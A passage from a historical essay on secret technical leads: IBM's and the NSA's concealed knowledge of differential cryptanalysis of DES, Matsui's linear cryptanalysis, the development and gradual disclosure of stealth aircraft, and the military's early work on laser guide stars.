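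4. Shuffle the 32 bits that come out, combine them with the left half, and swap the two halves.

The receiver runs the rounds backwards with the same key, which works whatever the S-box tables contain because ⊕ undoes itself. But the cipher's security depends heavily on the tables. Copying, shuffling and combining bits are all linear operations, so if the S-boxes were linear too, the whole cipher would reduce to simultaneous equations that an attacker could easily solve for the key.

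### The short key and the unexplained tables

One of the critics' two complaints was that an intelligence agency could try every key. In October 1975 Martin Hellman wrote to the Bureau that he and Whitfield Diffie thought the cipher "probably secure against commercial assault" but perhaps extremely vulnerable to an intelligence agency. He proposed a machine with a million chips, each testing a million keys a second. It would get through all 7.2 × 10^16 keys in about 20 hours, and he put its cost at $20 million. The Bureau's experts thought this far too optimistic. *Report of the Workshop on Cryptography in Support of Computer Security* (Branstad, Gait and Katzke, 1977) records that one participant at the September 1976 workshop guessed $200 million and said that nobody would ever build it. The critics turned out to be right about the trend toward cheaper searches. NIST's *Data Encryption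 Standard*, a short official history, records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a key-searching machine in 1998 for about $130,000. It took four and a half days on average to find a key.

How the key came to be 56 bits long is still unclear. Schneier (1996) wrote in *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* that IBM first submitted a cipher with a 112-bit key. According to an internal NSA history quoted in the online encyclopedia entry *Data encryption standard*, the agency tried to get IBM to go below 64 bits, and the two sides settled on 56. Tuchman told Konheim that the limit came from the chip. After investigating the NSA's role, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded in its *Unclassified Summary* (1978) that the agency had "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient". At least two of these accounts describe the NSA pushing for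 a shorter key, so the critics had some reason for suspicion.

The second complaint was that IBM would not say how it had chosen the numbers in the S-boxes, which were eight public tables. Critics worried that whoever chose them had hidden a *trap door*, a weakness that only its maker could exploit. At the 1976 workshop the designer (the report doesn't name him) agreed that the numbers were not random and said random ones would have been insecure. He said his team had derived its criteria independently, that they "coincided with some that were classified", and that the designers had agreed not to publish them. He denied there was a trap door and said 17 man-years of analysis had found no shortcut.

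Outside analysts at Lexar Corporation and Bell Laboratories examined the tables in the mid-1970s. Schneier reports that they found no usable weakness but several features they could not explain. The tables were closer to linear than random ones should have been. Lexar thought some structures had undoubtedly been put in to strengthen the cipher, while others appeared to weaken it. One workshop participant had also found no weakness, but he thought the structure looked like the kind that might hide a trap door.

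### How the attack works

Differential cryptanalysis is a *chosen-plaintext* attack, meaning the attacker must get a machine holding the secret key to encrypt messages he chooses. He has two messages encrypted and follows the difference between them, found by combining them with ⊕, through DES. He can't follow a single message because unknown key bits enter every S-box in every round.

Suppose that six bits *a* of the first message and six bits *b* of the second are on their way into the same S-box. DES combines both with the same key bits *k*, and the difference becomes

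(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

The key cancels, as the Lorenz key did when Tiltman combined two messages sent with the same settings. The attacker therefore knows how the two inputs to the S-box differ, though he knows neither input. The copying and shuffling steps copy and shuffle the difference in the same way, so he can follow it through them too.

The S-boxes are harder, because two inputs with a known difference can produce outputs with many different differences. But these are not equally likely. An S-box has 64 possible inputs, which form 32 pairs for any given difference. Biham and Shamir (1990), in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, tabulated the results for every box. For the first S-box and the input difference 110100, they are:

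| Output difference | Pairs that produce it, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| 0010 | 8 |
| 0111 | 6 |
| 0001 | 4 |
| 1101 | 4 |
| 0011 | 3 |
| 1000 | 3 |
| 1111 | 3 |
| 0100 | 1 |
| The other eight | 0 |

If the output differences were spread evenly, each of the 16 would come from two pairs. Instead, half of them never occur and 0010 occurs a quarter of the time, so an attacker who guesses 0010 will be right four times as often as he would be with an even spread.

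He then strings such bets together across the rounds. The chance that the whole string comes off is roughly the product of the separate chances, so it shrinks very quickly as rounds are added. The best string for DES takes two rounds and then starts again:

1. The attacker picks two messages whose right halves are identical and whose left halves differ by a particular amount, Δ.
2. In the first round the S-boxes get identical inputs from both messages and so give identical outputs. The only change is the swap, which moves Δ to the right half.
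3. In the second round Δ enters the S-boxes. It reaches only the first three of them. With probabilities of 7/32, 4/32 and 5/32, these three give the same output for both messages even though their inputs differ.
4. If all three do so, the difference coming out is zero. The swap moves Δ back to the left half, and everything is as it was at the start.

The chance of getting through both rounds is

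7/32 × 4/32 × 5/32 = 35/8192 ≈ 1/234

Six repetitions cover twelve rounds, with a probability of (1/234)^6, or about 2^−47. Biham and Shamir later found ways around the other four rounds, so twelve are enough to attack all sixteen. The attacker needs about 2^47 chosen messages of eight bytes each, or more than 10^15 bytes.

An attacker can recover key bits from a pair that has followed the pattern. The last round leaves one half of the block unchanged, so the attacker can read from the ciphertext which message bits were combined with the key to form each S-box's input. The pattern and the ciphertext together reveal the difference that came out of each S-box. Suppose the first S-box received the difference 110100 and put out the difference 0100. Only one pair of inputs in the table produces that result, so the first message's input must have been one of those two. Combining each of them with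 the known message bits leaves two candidates for six bits of the key, down from 64. A more common output difference narrows the key less, and 0010 would leave 16 candidates.

In the simplest version, the attacker then repeats this with many pairs and counts how often each possible value of the key bits comes up. Most pairs don't follow the pattern and produce values more or less at random, but every pair that does follow it produces the right value, which eventually stands out. He can then find the remaining key bits by brute force.

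### The open discovery, 1988–1992

Researchers working in the open reached the attack in stages. In 1988 Bert den Boer broke a four-round version of FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese telephone company NTT, by comparing the encryptions of two related messages. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, of the Weizmann Institute in Israel, started work on the subject that year. In 1989 Shamir demonstrated an attack on an eight-round version of DES at a conference but did not explain how it worked. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, in an attack on FEAL, and Biham and Shamir's papers soon followed.

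The attack in their 1990 paper broke eight-round DES in under two minutes on a personal computer and beat brute force against versions with up to 15 rounds. Against the full 16 rounds it took 2^58 steps, four times the 2^56 needed to try every key. Differential cryptanalysis did not beat brute force on full DES until the 2^47 attack in 1992.

Other ciphers were far weaker than DES against differential cryptanalysis. Breaking eight-round FEAL took fewer than 2,000 ciphertexts. Breaking a faster variant of DES, whose designer had claimed it was just as secure, took six encryptions and less than a fifth of a second. Biham and Shamir also tested modified versions of DES. Random S-boxes made it very easy to break. Even keeping IBM's eight S-boxes and changing only their order could reduce the complexity of breaking all 16 rounds from 2^58 to 2^46. DES's resistance to the attack therefore depended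 on both the contents and the order of its S-boxes, and Biham and Shamir wrote that their attack showed the "crucial role" of the unpublished design rules.

The 1992 result is a break in the academic sense. Going from 2^56 to 2^47 saves about nine bits of key, and the 1976 workshop had agreed that saving eight to ten would be significant. But an attacker can run the 2^56 trials on his own computers, whereas he needs the victim's machine to encrypt the 2^47 messages for him. This would take about 190 years at 1.5 megabits of chosen data a second. Schneier's figure of almost three years is much too low, apparently because he counted each 64-bit block as one bit.

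### What IBM knew

*The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, May 1994) confirmed that the IBM team had known about differential cryptanalysis by 1974. Don Coppersmith, one of the Yorktown mathematicians, wrote that the team called it the "T attack" and had designed the S-boxes and the shuffling step to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, the team kept quiet, because publishing the design criteria would have revealed an attack that worked on many ciphers and so weakened the United States' advantage over other countries in cryptography.

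He also published the criteria. Several of them force a small difference to spread. For example, if two inputs to an S-box differ in one bit, the outputs must differ in at least two, and the shuffle sends those two bits to different S-boxes in the next round. Another criterion allows no more than eight of the 32 pairs with a given input difference to share an output difference. The entry of 8 in the table above is at this limit. Each S-box that a difference reaches therefore cuts the probability that the attacker's prediction holds by a factor of at least four. With one exception, the spreading rules make a difference reach at least 1.6 S-boxes per round on average.

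The exception is the two-round pattern that Biham and Shamir used. The IBM team had also found it, and they added a criterion specifically for it, which was to choose tables that made the product of the three probabilities as small as possible. They reduced that product to 35/8192. With only the general limit of one quarter per box, the pattern could have had a probability of 1/64, and six repetitions would then have taken about 2^36 messages. The extra criterion made the attack require more than two thousand times as many messages.

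Coppersmith's claim has better support than GCHQ's had in 1997, when historians had only retyped papers as evidence. The S-boxes had been in print since March 1975, so nobody could have altered them afterwards, and tables this resistant to one particular attack are very unlikely to have come about by luck. His account still deserves some suspicion, because he had helped design the S-boxes, admitted to strong opinions about DES, and claimed an earlier, secret discovery after Biham and Shamir had published theirs.

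The first published use of the idea came in 1988 and the general method followed in 1990, so IBM's knowledge lead was 14 to 16 years. This was several times longer than GCHQ's lead in public-key cryptography. The concealment lasted about 20 years, from 1974 to 1994. The lead was probably so long partly because few people outside government were working on ciphers of this kind when it began. According to NIST's history, there was little academic study in the 1970s, and DES itself created much of the field by giving people something to attack.

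### Did the NSA know first?

The NSA may well have known about differential cryptanalysis long before DES, as writers on cryptography often say, but the evidence for this is less direct than the evidence that IBM knew. Coppersmith described what his own team at IBM knew, but did not say what the NSA knew before the two sides talked. His explanation for the secrecy fits whether the NSA was protecting an old secret of its own or had just learned of a valuable new attack from IBM.

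Several accounts say the NSA led. Dickie George, who was on one of the agency's evaluation teams in the 1970s, gave the agency's version at a 2011 conference. Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011) quotes him as saying "We had to change the S-boxes" and reports that the aim was to make them withstand practical attacks. He had spent a year going through the agency's old documents, though he admitted that the different teams' notes did not all agree. The internal NSA history also says the agency worked with IBM to strengthen the S-boxes. NIST's history reports that Tuchman told one of the public workshops he had changed them to meet a security requirement he had not previously known about.

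Tuchman, however, told Konheim by email that IBM Research had found the T attack. The designer at the 1976 workshop said that the team had derived its criteria independently and that the published cipher was exactly the one IBM had designed and submitted. The Senate committee found that the NSA had "indirectly assisted" in developing the S-boxes but that IBM had invented the cipher and made all the relevant decisions.

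These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Tuchman worked at Kingston and the T attack came from Yorktown, so the requirement that was new to him could have come from IBM colleagues there. It could also have come from the NSA, adding to what IBM had already worked out. IBM told the government's critics that the agency's testing had brought out sensitive information, which suggests that the NSA contributed something, but no released document shows what it was.

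The best evidence that the NSA already knew about differential cryptanalysis is the designer's remark in 1976 that some of his criteria matched classified ones. He said this fourteen years before the attack was published, when it could only add to suspicion about the cipher. If he was right, the agency had rules for building S-boxes that resembled IBM's, and it is hard to see why it would have had them without some version of the attack. A match on some criteria doesn't show that the agency had the whole method, but it probably had at least part of it before IBM did. Nothing released gives a date for an NSA discovery, so any figure for the NSA's own lead would be a guess.

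IBM's independence is also in some doubt, because the company had links to classified work. Feistel had led a group of cryptanalysts at an Air Force research center in the 1950s, and Konheim thought Feistel might have seen secret design techniques there. One of IBM's consultants, the mathematician James Simons, had worked for a think tank that did research for the NSA. But Feistel does not seem to have brought the T attack with him to IBM. Biham and Shamir reported that they could break an eight-round version of his Lucifer cipher with fewer than 60 ciphertexts, which would be surprising if he had designed it with the attack in mind. IBM's science advisers decided in May 1973 that the company needed its own codebreaking skills, and the attack may date from the following year or so.

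If IBM did discover differential cryptanalysis on its own, a small commercial team took perhaps a few years to find a technique that the NSA, with its near-monopoly on expertise, thought worth hiding. In that case, the secret owed less to the agency's superior ability than to how few other people were looking.

### A company's silence and a visible clue

Most of the people who kept this secret worked outside government. Coppersmith listed ten developers at two IBM sites, and consultants were also involved. Publishing would have brought them academic credit and cleared IBM of the charge that it had sold the public a rigged cipher. The Senate committee recorded IBM's explanation that the NSA had asked the company not to discuss what it had learned, and IBM complied. Tuchman told Konheim he believed the agency had cared most about keeping the criteria secret. Konheim left in 1982 for the University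 of California, where he taught cryptography to undergraduates for years, and the secret still did not become public.

Coppersmith gave national security as the reason, but IBM also had commercial interests. It needed the government's approval for the standard, and it knew the government could restrict what it disclosed. In October 1973 the authorities had put a secrecy order on Feistel's patent application, forbidding IBM to disclose its contents, and had lifted it four weeks later. Feistel had already described his ideas in *Scientific American*, so the order protected very little. Victor Siber, an IBM patent lawyer, suspected that it was a bargaining chip.

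The silence hurt other people. NTT's designers built FEAL in the 1980s without knowing about the attack, and had to keep patching it as researchers published attacks on it. This was presumably why the NSA wanted secrecy, since it might be able to read messages encrypted with a foreign cipher that had this weakness. DES users were better off, because the cipher protected them without their needing to understand how, but they had to put up with more than a decade of rumors about a trap door.

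The rumors show how much outsiders could work out from a published design. Hellman, Diffie, Merkle and four others analyzed the S-boxes at Stanford in the autumn of 1976, and Coppersmith credits them with recovering several of IBM's criteria by reverse engineering. By 1990 Biham and Shamir could list five known design principles, three of which specified how an S-box's outputs must differ when its inputs differ in certain ways. In hindsight these three rules come close to describing the attack, because a cipher needs them only if somebody might be tracking differences. Yet researchers who published openly took more than a decade to draw that conclusion.

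Critics of DES knew that something about its design was being kept secret, whereas no outsider had known that there was a secret about Colossus. The designer had said in 1976 that he was withholding his criteria, and the Senate committee repeated this in 1978. The tables contained a hidden strength, but the critics, who had noticed their structure and knew that the NSA was involved, reasonably guessed that they hid a weakness. The critics had more success with the key length, which they could assess by multiplication alone.

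### Linear cryptanalysis

In 1993 Mitsuru Matsui, of Mitsubishi Electric, published a second general attack on DES, which IBM had not foreseen. The attack, described in *Linear Cryptanalysis Method for DES Cipher*, relies on a *linear approximation* of the cipher. An attacker uses ⊕ to combine certain bits of the message and the ciphertext into a single bit. In a perfect cipher, this bit would equal a given combination of key bits exactly half the time. In DES, for the best choice of bits, it does so slightly more often, with a probability of 1/2 + 2^−24, according to *Partitioning Cryptanalysis*.

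To use this, the attacker collects a large number of messages with their ciphertexts, works out the single bit for each one and counts the zeros. If more than half are zeros, the combination of key bits is probably 0, and otherwise probably 1. This is close to what Colossus did when it counted how often a test on the Lorenz tape came out false. Halving the bias quadruples the number of messages needed to tell it from chance, and a bias of 2^−24 takes something like 2^48 messages. Matsui also had versions that recovered more key bits from fewer messages.

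Coppersmith estimated that the attack needed about 10^14 characters of text, a tenth as many as differential cryptanalysis. The attacker also only has to know the contents of the messages, not choose them, which is far easier. Coppersmith still didn't consider the attack a practical threat, because collecting that much text from one machine would be a huge job and trying every key would be simpler.

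DES resisted linear cryptanalysis partly by accident. One of IBM's criteria was that no single output bit of an S-box should be close to a linear function of the input bits. The attack can also use combinations of output bits, and a criterion covering those would have given better protection. As far as Coppersmith could remember, the team had no such criterion. He suggested that future ciphers should have one, along with bigger S-boxes or more rounds.

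So the team was about sixteen years ahead on one attack but apparently had no lead on a closely related one that became public three years after the first. The same may be true of the NSA. George said the agency checked DES partly to make sure that no attack beat brute force. If its analysts had known about linear cryptanalysis in 1975, they could easily have asked for the missing criterion. But they may have known about the attack and decided it was too impractical to matter, or preferred to leave the weakness in.

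After Coppersmith's disclosure, Shamir challenged him to say that he had found no stronger attack on DES since. Schneier reported that, as of 1996, Coppersmith had chosen not to answer. His silence is weak evidence, because he had already kept one such secret for the NSA and might decline to discuss the subject whether or not he had another.

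## Stealth aircraft and laser-corrected telescopes, 1974–1991

In the 1973 Arab–Israeli War, Soviet-made air defenses destroyed many of Israel's American-made attack aircraft. American pilots had faced similar defenses over Vietnam, and the Pentagon doubted that its aircraft could survive a war in Europe. In 1974 the US Air Force and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds the Pentagon's riskier research, started a program to build aircraft that radar could barely detect, using what became known as *stealth* technology.

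Much of the physics behind stealth aircraft had already been published, some of it in a book by a Soviet scientist. Westwick (2021) reports in *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies* that the Soviets also knew about the American program by 1975. Even so, no Russian or Chinese stealth aircraft flew until 2010. The American lead therefore depended much less on secret ideas than the leads in cryptography did.

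### Radar range and the fourth root

A radar sends out radio waves and detects their echo. An object's *radar cross-section*, σ, measures how large it appears to radar, in square meters. This can be very different from the object's real size.

By the time the waves reach an aircraft at distance *R*, they have spread over an area proportional to R², so the aircraft intercepts a share proportional to σ/R². The echo spreads out in the same way on its return, which divides its strength by R² again:

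received power ∝ σ / R⁴

The radar needs some minimum echo to tell an aircraft from background noise. At the greatest range where it can do this, σ/R⁴ equals a fixed number, so the range is proportional to the fourth root of σ. If a radar can detect an aircraft of 10 square meters at 200 km, its range against smaller cross-sections is:

| Radar cross-section (square meters) | Detection range (km) |
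|---|---|
| 10 | 200 |
| 1 | 112 |
| 0.1 | 63 |
| 0.01 | 36 |
| 0.001 | 20 |

Removing nine-tenths of an aircraft's echo still leaves the radar with more than half its detection range. DARPA and the Air Force wanted to cut the range to a tenth, so they needed a cross-section 10,000 times smaller. Westwick points out that an aircraft physically shrunk by that factor would be the size of a gnat.

A cut of this size would change an air war. Defenders who detect an aircraft flying at 900 km/h from 200 km away have about 13 minutes' warning, but only 80 seconds if they detect it from 20 km. A line of radars 200 km apart would overlap heavily against ordinary aircraft but leave gaps of 160 km against one detectable only within 20 km.

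### Flat panels and absorbing sheets

Designers can reduce an aircraft's radar echo by shaping the aircraft to deflect radar waves away from the receiver or by using materials that absorb them. Westwick judges that shape mattered more.

A flat metal panel reflects radar much as a mirror reflects light, so it returns a strong echo only to a radar that faces it almost squarely. A rounded fuselage nearly always has some patch that faces the radar. The F-117, the first stealth aircraft to enter service, therefore has a surface of flat facets, tilted so that few ever face a radar on the ground or in another aircraft. The later B-2 bomber gets the same effect from calculated curves.

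Absorbing material reduces some of the remaining radar echoes. According to the F-117 Stealth Fighter Association's *F-117 Development*, the material on the prototypes came in linoleum-like sheets that workers cut to shape and bonded to the skin. Before every flight, ground crews had to fill the gaps around doors and panels with conductive tape and cover them with more of the material. A single loose screw could ruin the effect. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Technology of 'Stealth' Warplanes Keeps on Developing*, the Lockheed engineer Alan Brown explained that even the canopy needed treatment, because the pilot's head would otherwise be a major source of echoes.

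### Ufimtsev's edge waves

The edges between the tilted panels still scatter waves in many directions. By the 1950s engineers could calculate reflections from large surfaces with a simple method called physical optics, but it was unreliable for edges.

Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on this problem from 1954 at the Soviet Defense Ministry's main radar institute in Moscow. He published papers on it from 1957 and then a book. Radar waves produce electric currents in a metal surface, and these currents give off the echo. Physical optics assumes that the current at each point on the illuminated side is the same as on an endless flat sheet touching the body there, and that the shadowed side has no current at all. Ufimtsev (1962), in *Method of Edge Waves in the Physical Theory of Diffraction*, called this the "uniform" part of the current, j⁰, and wrote the true current as

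j = j⁰ + j¹

The "nonuniform" part, j¹, is mostly within about one wavelength of an edge, a bend or a point. He had no formula for it on a complicated body, but he found a way to calculate the waves it gives off:

1. Close to an edge, treat the body as an endless wedge with the same angle. Physicists had known the exact solution for a wedge since 1896.
2. Subtract the waves that physical optics predicts for the wedge. What remains comes from the extra current at the edge.
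3. Do this for every edge of the body and add the results to the ordinary physical-optics answer.
4. For more accuracy, follow the wave from each edge along the surface to the next edge, where it scatters again.

The correction can be much larger than the original answer. Ufimtsev (2018) compared both methods with experiments in *50 Лет Физической Теории Дифракции (ФТД)*, a lecture on fifty years of the theory, and found that physical optics could give an echo 1,000 times too weak. By the fourth-root rule, a designer who trusted that figure would expect radar to detect the object at less than a fifth of the true distance. This error matters most for a stealth aircraft, because its panels reflect radar waves elsewhere and the edges produce much of the remaining echo.

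Ufimtsev also calculated how much absorbing materials could reduce scattering, prompted by a project to develop a material that would cut scattered power by a factor of 10,000, the same factor DARPA later chose. He showed that even a perfectly black body scatters half as much total power as a perfectly reflecting one. Nearly all of this power goes forward into the body's shadow, so it doesn't reach an ordinary radar, which transmits and receives from the same place. But it means that no coating can completely hide an object from receivers in every direction.

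None of this was secret. A US Air Force translation unit produced an English version of Ufimtsev's book in 1971 and put no restrictions on who could read it. The foreword mentioned that some of the results were of interest for radar.

Ufimtsev said in his lecture that his institute used his theory to calculate radar echoes from ballistic missiles, and that Soviet test ranges widely used his results for calibration. Soviet aircraft designers, however, seem to have had no use for it. According to The Moscow Times' *Soviet Scientist Unlocked the Secret of Stealth*, Ufimtsev told a reporter that senior Soviet designers were "absolutely uninterested" in his theories. The popular story is that the Soviet Union ignored the book and the United States built stealth aircraft from it, and his remark encouraged the first half of that story.

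The second half of the story is also too simple, because Ufimtsev's theory was a valuable improvement to a field that already existed in both countries. According to Sandboxx's *The birth of stealth*, the American company Convair began designing an aircraft with a low radar cross-section, the Kingfish, in 1957, five years before Ufimtsev's book. The Air Force had been funding research on radar scattering at the universities of Michigan and Ohio State since the 1950s, and the research was first applied to warheads re-entering the atmosphere. The American mathematician Joseph Keller had his own theory of how edges scatter waves, though it gave infinite answers in some places, such as the boundary of a shadow.

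### From equations to an aircraft

In the mid-1970s Denys Overholser, a software engineer at Lockheed, came across a translation of Ufimtsev's work. Lockheed Martin's *Denys Overholser* (2026), an obituary, credits it with giving him the idea that engineers could predict an aircraft's radar echo before building it. He wrote a program called ECHO 1 to do so. The F-117 Stealth Fighter Association's account doesn't mention Ufimtsev. It starts with Bill Schroeder, a Lockheed designer who sketched an aircraft with no curved surfaces and asked Overholser to calculate its radar cross-section. Westwick writes that both companies that went on to build stealth aircraft used the theory, but that Northrop's engineers used it more than Lockheed's. Ufimtsev's work probably helped Lockheed, but less than the popular story suggests.

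DARPA's *Stealth*, a short official history, attributes the F-117's strange appearance to ECHO 1, which could calculate only in two dimensions and so pushed the designers toward flat panels. Northrop gave its aerodynamics experts more say and ended up with a curved design. The curves counted against Northrop in the contest for the F-117 but helped it win the contract for the long-range B-2 in 1981.

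DARPA initially left Lockheed out of the competition because it did not know that the company had secretly built spy planes for the CIA with shapes and coatings that reduced their radar echoes. DARPA let Lockheed in, on a contract worth one dollar, only after the CIA allowed the company to discuss that work.

The Skunk Works, Lockheed's secret design shop, tested a ten-foot wooden model called the Hopeless Diamond on a pole in the Mojave Desert. The radar operator could not find it until a bird landed on top. In March 1976 Lockheed and Northrop took larger models to a more sensitive radar range at White Sands, New Mexico, where the pole gave a stronger echo than Lockheed's model, so Lockheed had to build a better pole. Lockheed won the competition that April and received the contract for two small test aircraft, code-named Have Blue.

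Have Blue first flew on December 1, 1977, according to the Air Force writer Ponder in *December 1st is an historic day for “stealth” fighters*. (The F-117 Stealth Fighter Association puts the contract in early 1977 and the flight in early 1978, but Westwick's figure of 20 months from contract to flight fits the official date.) Flat panels made the aircraft unstable in every direction, so a computer had to make constant small corrections faster than a human pilot could. Lockheed adapted this control system from the F-16 fighter.

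Both test aircraft eventually crashed, but by then they had met the program's aims. Most missile-guiding ground radars could detect Have Blue only when it was already too close for the missiles to hit. Only one airborne radar, on the E-3 surveillance aircraft, could detect it, and only at short range.

The Air Force ordered the full-size F-117 in late 1978. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Black Jet* (1990) dates its first flight to June 18, 1981, and its entry into service to October 26, 1983. Much of the aircraft used existing technology. The brakes were a type used on a business jet, the navigation system came from the B-52 bomber, and the engines were versions of those in a Navy fighter.

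### A secret that came out in pieces

The stealth program began in 1974 at the lowest level of classification, and information about it leaked for the first two years. By 1975 the Soviets had learned of it from American trade magazines, chiefly *Aviation Week*. In 1976, as the serious work began, the Pentagon raised the program to the highest level of classification, which kept it secret even from most members of Congress. The research was already known to exist, but the new rules could still protect what Lockheed was about to build.

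Defense Secretary Harold Brown confirmed the existence of stealth at a press conference on August 22, 1980. His military reason was deterrence, which requires the enemy to know that a weapon exists, and he said that the potential "already has the effect". He also had a political reason. The election was ten weeks away, President Carter's opponents were attacking him for canceling the B-1 bomber, and a radar-evading aircraft gave Carter a good answer.

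The announcement did little to help outsiders judge how far the work had got. In May 1983, *Stealth Technology* (Middleton, 1983), a New York Times article based on Air Force sources, reported that nobody had yet produced a prototype. In fact, Have Blue had flown more than five years earlier, and the F-117 was five months from entering service.

Reporters later had a better idea of how many aircraft there were than of what they looked like. *What You Don't See Is What You Get*, a press article published before the official acknowledgment, reported at least 50 secret Lockheed strike fighters. The Air Force eventually took delivery of 59. In 1986 the Testor Corporation, a hobby company, released a popular plastic kit of the "F-19 stealth fighter". The kit had the wrong designation and the wrong shape, with smooth, rounded surfaces. In July of that year an F-117 crashed in the hills near Bakersfield,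 California. The Air Force sealed off the area and would not say what had crashed. Newspapers reported that it was a stealth fighter, but they had no picture of one.

The Pentagon acknowledged the F-117 in November 1988 and released one photograph, taken from an angle that hid much of the outline. Aviation Week's *From The Archives* recalls that the magazine's May 1, 1989 cover carried a grainy telephoto picture showing the sweep of the wings and the W-shaped rear edge. In December 1989 two F-117s took part in the invasion of Panama, where one pilot, confused by a late change of plan, dropped his bomb 325 yards wide. The Air Force showed the aircraft to the public at a base in Nevada on April 21, 1990, but still would not discuss most of the weapons it carried. In January 1991 F-117s bombed Baghdad on the first night of the Gulf War, and Iraq's defenses shot down none of them during the war.

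| What outsiders learned | When it was first true | When it became public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States was working on stealth | 1974 | 1975 in the trade press, August 1980 officially | 1 year, or 6 |
| The F-117 existed | June 1981 | November 1988 officially, earlier in the press | Up to 7½ years |
| What its full outline looked like | June 1981 | May 1989 | Almost 8 years |
| How well it worked in a major war | January 1991 | January 1991 | None |

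Hiding the details for that long took a large organization. By 1990 the unit that flew the F-117 had 2,500 military staff and 1,000 civilians. For years many of them flew each week to a remote airfield at Tonopah, Nevada, worked at night and returned to their families four days later, unable to tell anyone where they had been. Secrecy also made training harder, because pilots had to learn to fly a new single-seat aircraft in the dark and couldn't train in daylight until the government acknowledged the aircraft. Westwick estimates that security added about 15 percent to the cost of the B-2.

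Outsiders found the aircraft's performance hardest to judge. Published estimates of the B-2's radar cross-section ran from 5 square meters down to a millionth of a square meter. For the radar in the example above, the first figure gives a detection range of 168 km and the second 3.6 km. A Soviet planner who read everything in print would have known that the bomber was coming, but not whether his radars could detect it. Westwick notes that the CIA did not entirely mind the leaks, because they mixed fact with fantasy.

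### The replication lag

In February 1986 the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet ‘Stealth’ Plane Believed Spotted* reported a newsletter's claim that American satellites had photographed a suspected Soviet stealth prototype. If the aircraft existed, it never entered service. The CIA concluded in a 1988 memo that the Soviets probably understood the American programs well and had started one of their own, according to The National Interest's *Desperate for Intel, the Soviets Carefully Read One Western Reporter*. The reporter, aviation writer Bill Sweetman, accounted for 40 percent of the Western press citations in Soviet writing on stealth.

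DARPA dates Russia's first flight of a stealth combat aircraft, the Su-57, to 2010 and China's first to 2011. The replication lag is therefore about 29 years from the F-117's first flight, or 32 from Have Blue's. China put its aircraft into service in 2018, and the Russian air force received its first production Su-57 at the end of 2020. Measured by entry into service, the lag is about 34 years for China and 37 for Russia.

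These figures probably overstate how long a determined rival would have needed. The Su-57 and its Chinese counterpart are supersonic fighters, so they resemble the American F-22 more than the slower F-117. The F-22 entered service in 2005, about 13 years before the Chinese fighter and 15 years before the Su-57. Russia could also hardly afford to build new combat aircraft for most of the decade after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991.

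Still, the lag was long, even though the Soviets knew the theory. The CIA's *Soviet Work on Radar Cross Section Reduction*, an assessment of Soviet open literature, found that they understood it about as well as the Americans but had worse practical results. Westwick attributes much of the difficulty to manufacturing. Workers had to make large panels and complicated curves to tighter tolerances than the industry had ever achieved, and the absorbing materials changed with temperature, pressure and humidity. Kelly Johnson, who founded the Skunk Works, said the Soviets could not have copied one of his earlier aircraft, the SR-71, even from the blueprints, because they could not cut, shape and weld titanium as Lockheed did. Johnson was not a neutral judge, but later events support him. Serbian forces shot down an F-117 in March 1999 and kept the wreckage, yet no Russian or Chinese stealth aircraft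 flew for more than ten years afterward.

### Laser guide stars

While Lockheed was building the F-117, other military researchers were secretly learning to remove the blur from telescope images. Astronomers independently found the central idea within a few years, but were still well behind in making it work when the government declassified the research.

Turbulence in the air bends starlight by constantly changing amounts, which makes stars twinkle and smears their images. According to Physics Today's *Making Stars to See Stars* (1992), a ten-meter telescope could in theory resolve details fifty times finer than the atmosphere allows even on the best nights. In 1953 the astronomer Horace Babcock proposed a way to correct the blurring, now called *adaptive optics*. The telescope measures how the air has distorted the light from a bright star, then bends a flexible mirror to cancel the distortion.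 It must repeat this every few milliseconds, before the air changes. The star must also appear very close to the object under study, and for visible light less than one percent of the sky has a bright enough star nearby.

In 1981 Julius Feinleib of Adaptive Optics Associates proposed a way around this in a classified document for DARPA. A laser beam shone into the sky scatters off air molecules, and the glow a few kilometers up can take the place of the star, so astronomers could put a guide star wherever they needed one. But because this artificial star is so low, its light reaches the telescope as a narrow cone and misses some of the air that a real star's light crosses on its way to the edges of the mirror. The resulting error is worse for larger telescopes. To reduce it, the physicist Will Happer proposed tuning the laser to make a layer of sodium atoms glow 90 to 100 km up, far above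 the turbulence. He did so in a classified 1982 report for JASON, a group of scientists who advise the Pentagon. At that height, sodium glows more than 10,000 times brighter than air would with the same laser.

The military wanted to photograph satellites and aim laser weapons at them, but the use for astronomy was obvious at once. Some people at the 1982 meeting were sorry they could not tell astronomers.

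Robert Fugate's group at Kirtland Air Force Base in New Mexico tested the lower type of guide star in 1983. They pointed the laser almost exactly at Polaris and found that the distortion measured from the artificial star closely matched that from the real one. The experiment measured the distortion but did not correct it. A team from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory did so in August 1988, using a telescope in Hawaii and a mirror with 241 movable points, which took its new shape within half a millisecond of the laser pulse. In February 1989 Fugate's group continuously corrected the distortion on a larger telescope and made its infrared images ten times sharper.

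Renaud Foy and Antoine Labeyrie, working in France, published the idea of artificial guide stars in 1985. The Defense Department's knowledge lead was therefore about four years. In 1987 Laird Thompson and Chet Gardner, at the University of Illinois, began experiments without knowing that the Defense Department had already done the same work.

The secret researchers could see this happening in the open journals, and Wayne van Citters, an official at the National Science Foundation, told them that astronomers were about to redo much of their work. Fugate and others pressed the government to release the work so that taxpayers would not pay for the same research twice. It also helped that the Cold War was ending and that the government had canceled the ground-based laser weapon it had wanted much of the technology for. Even so, approval took about a year.

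Fugate made the announcement on May 27, 1991, to nearly 400 astronomers in Seattle, about ten years after Feinleib's proposal and six years after the idea appeared in the open literature. Duffner writes in *Revolutionary Imaging* that the audience fell completely silent for a moment when Fugate put up two images of a double star, an uncorrected one that showed almost nothing and a sharp corrected one. Some were stunned by how much the Defense Department had already done.

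### Leads in engineering and leads in ideas

A lead in ideas can end suddenly. Cocks worked out his version of public-key encryption in half an hour and described it in a few paragraphs, and anyone who saw them could have used it. A single outsider who has the same idea can also end the lead, as Foy and Labeyrie did with guide stars. The holders of such a lead therefore have to keep the idea itself secret, and they cannot know how close anyone else is.

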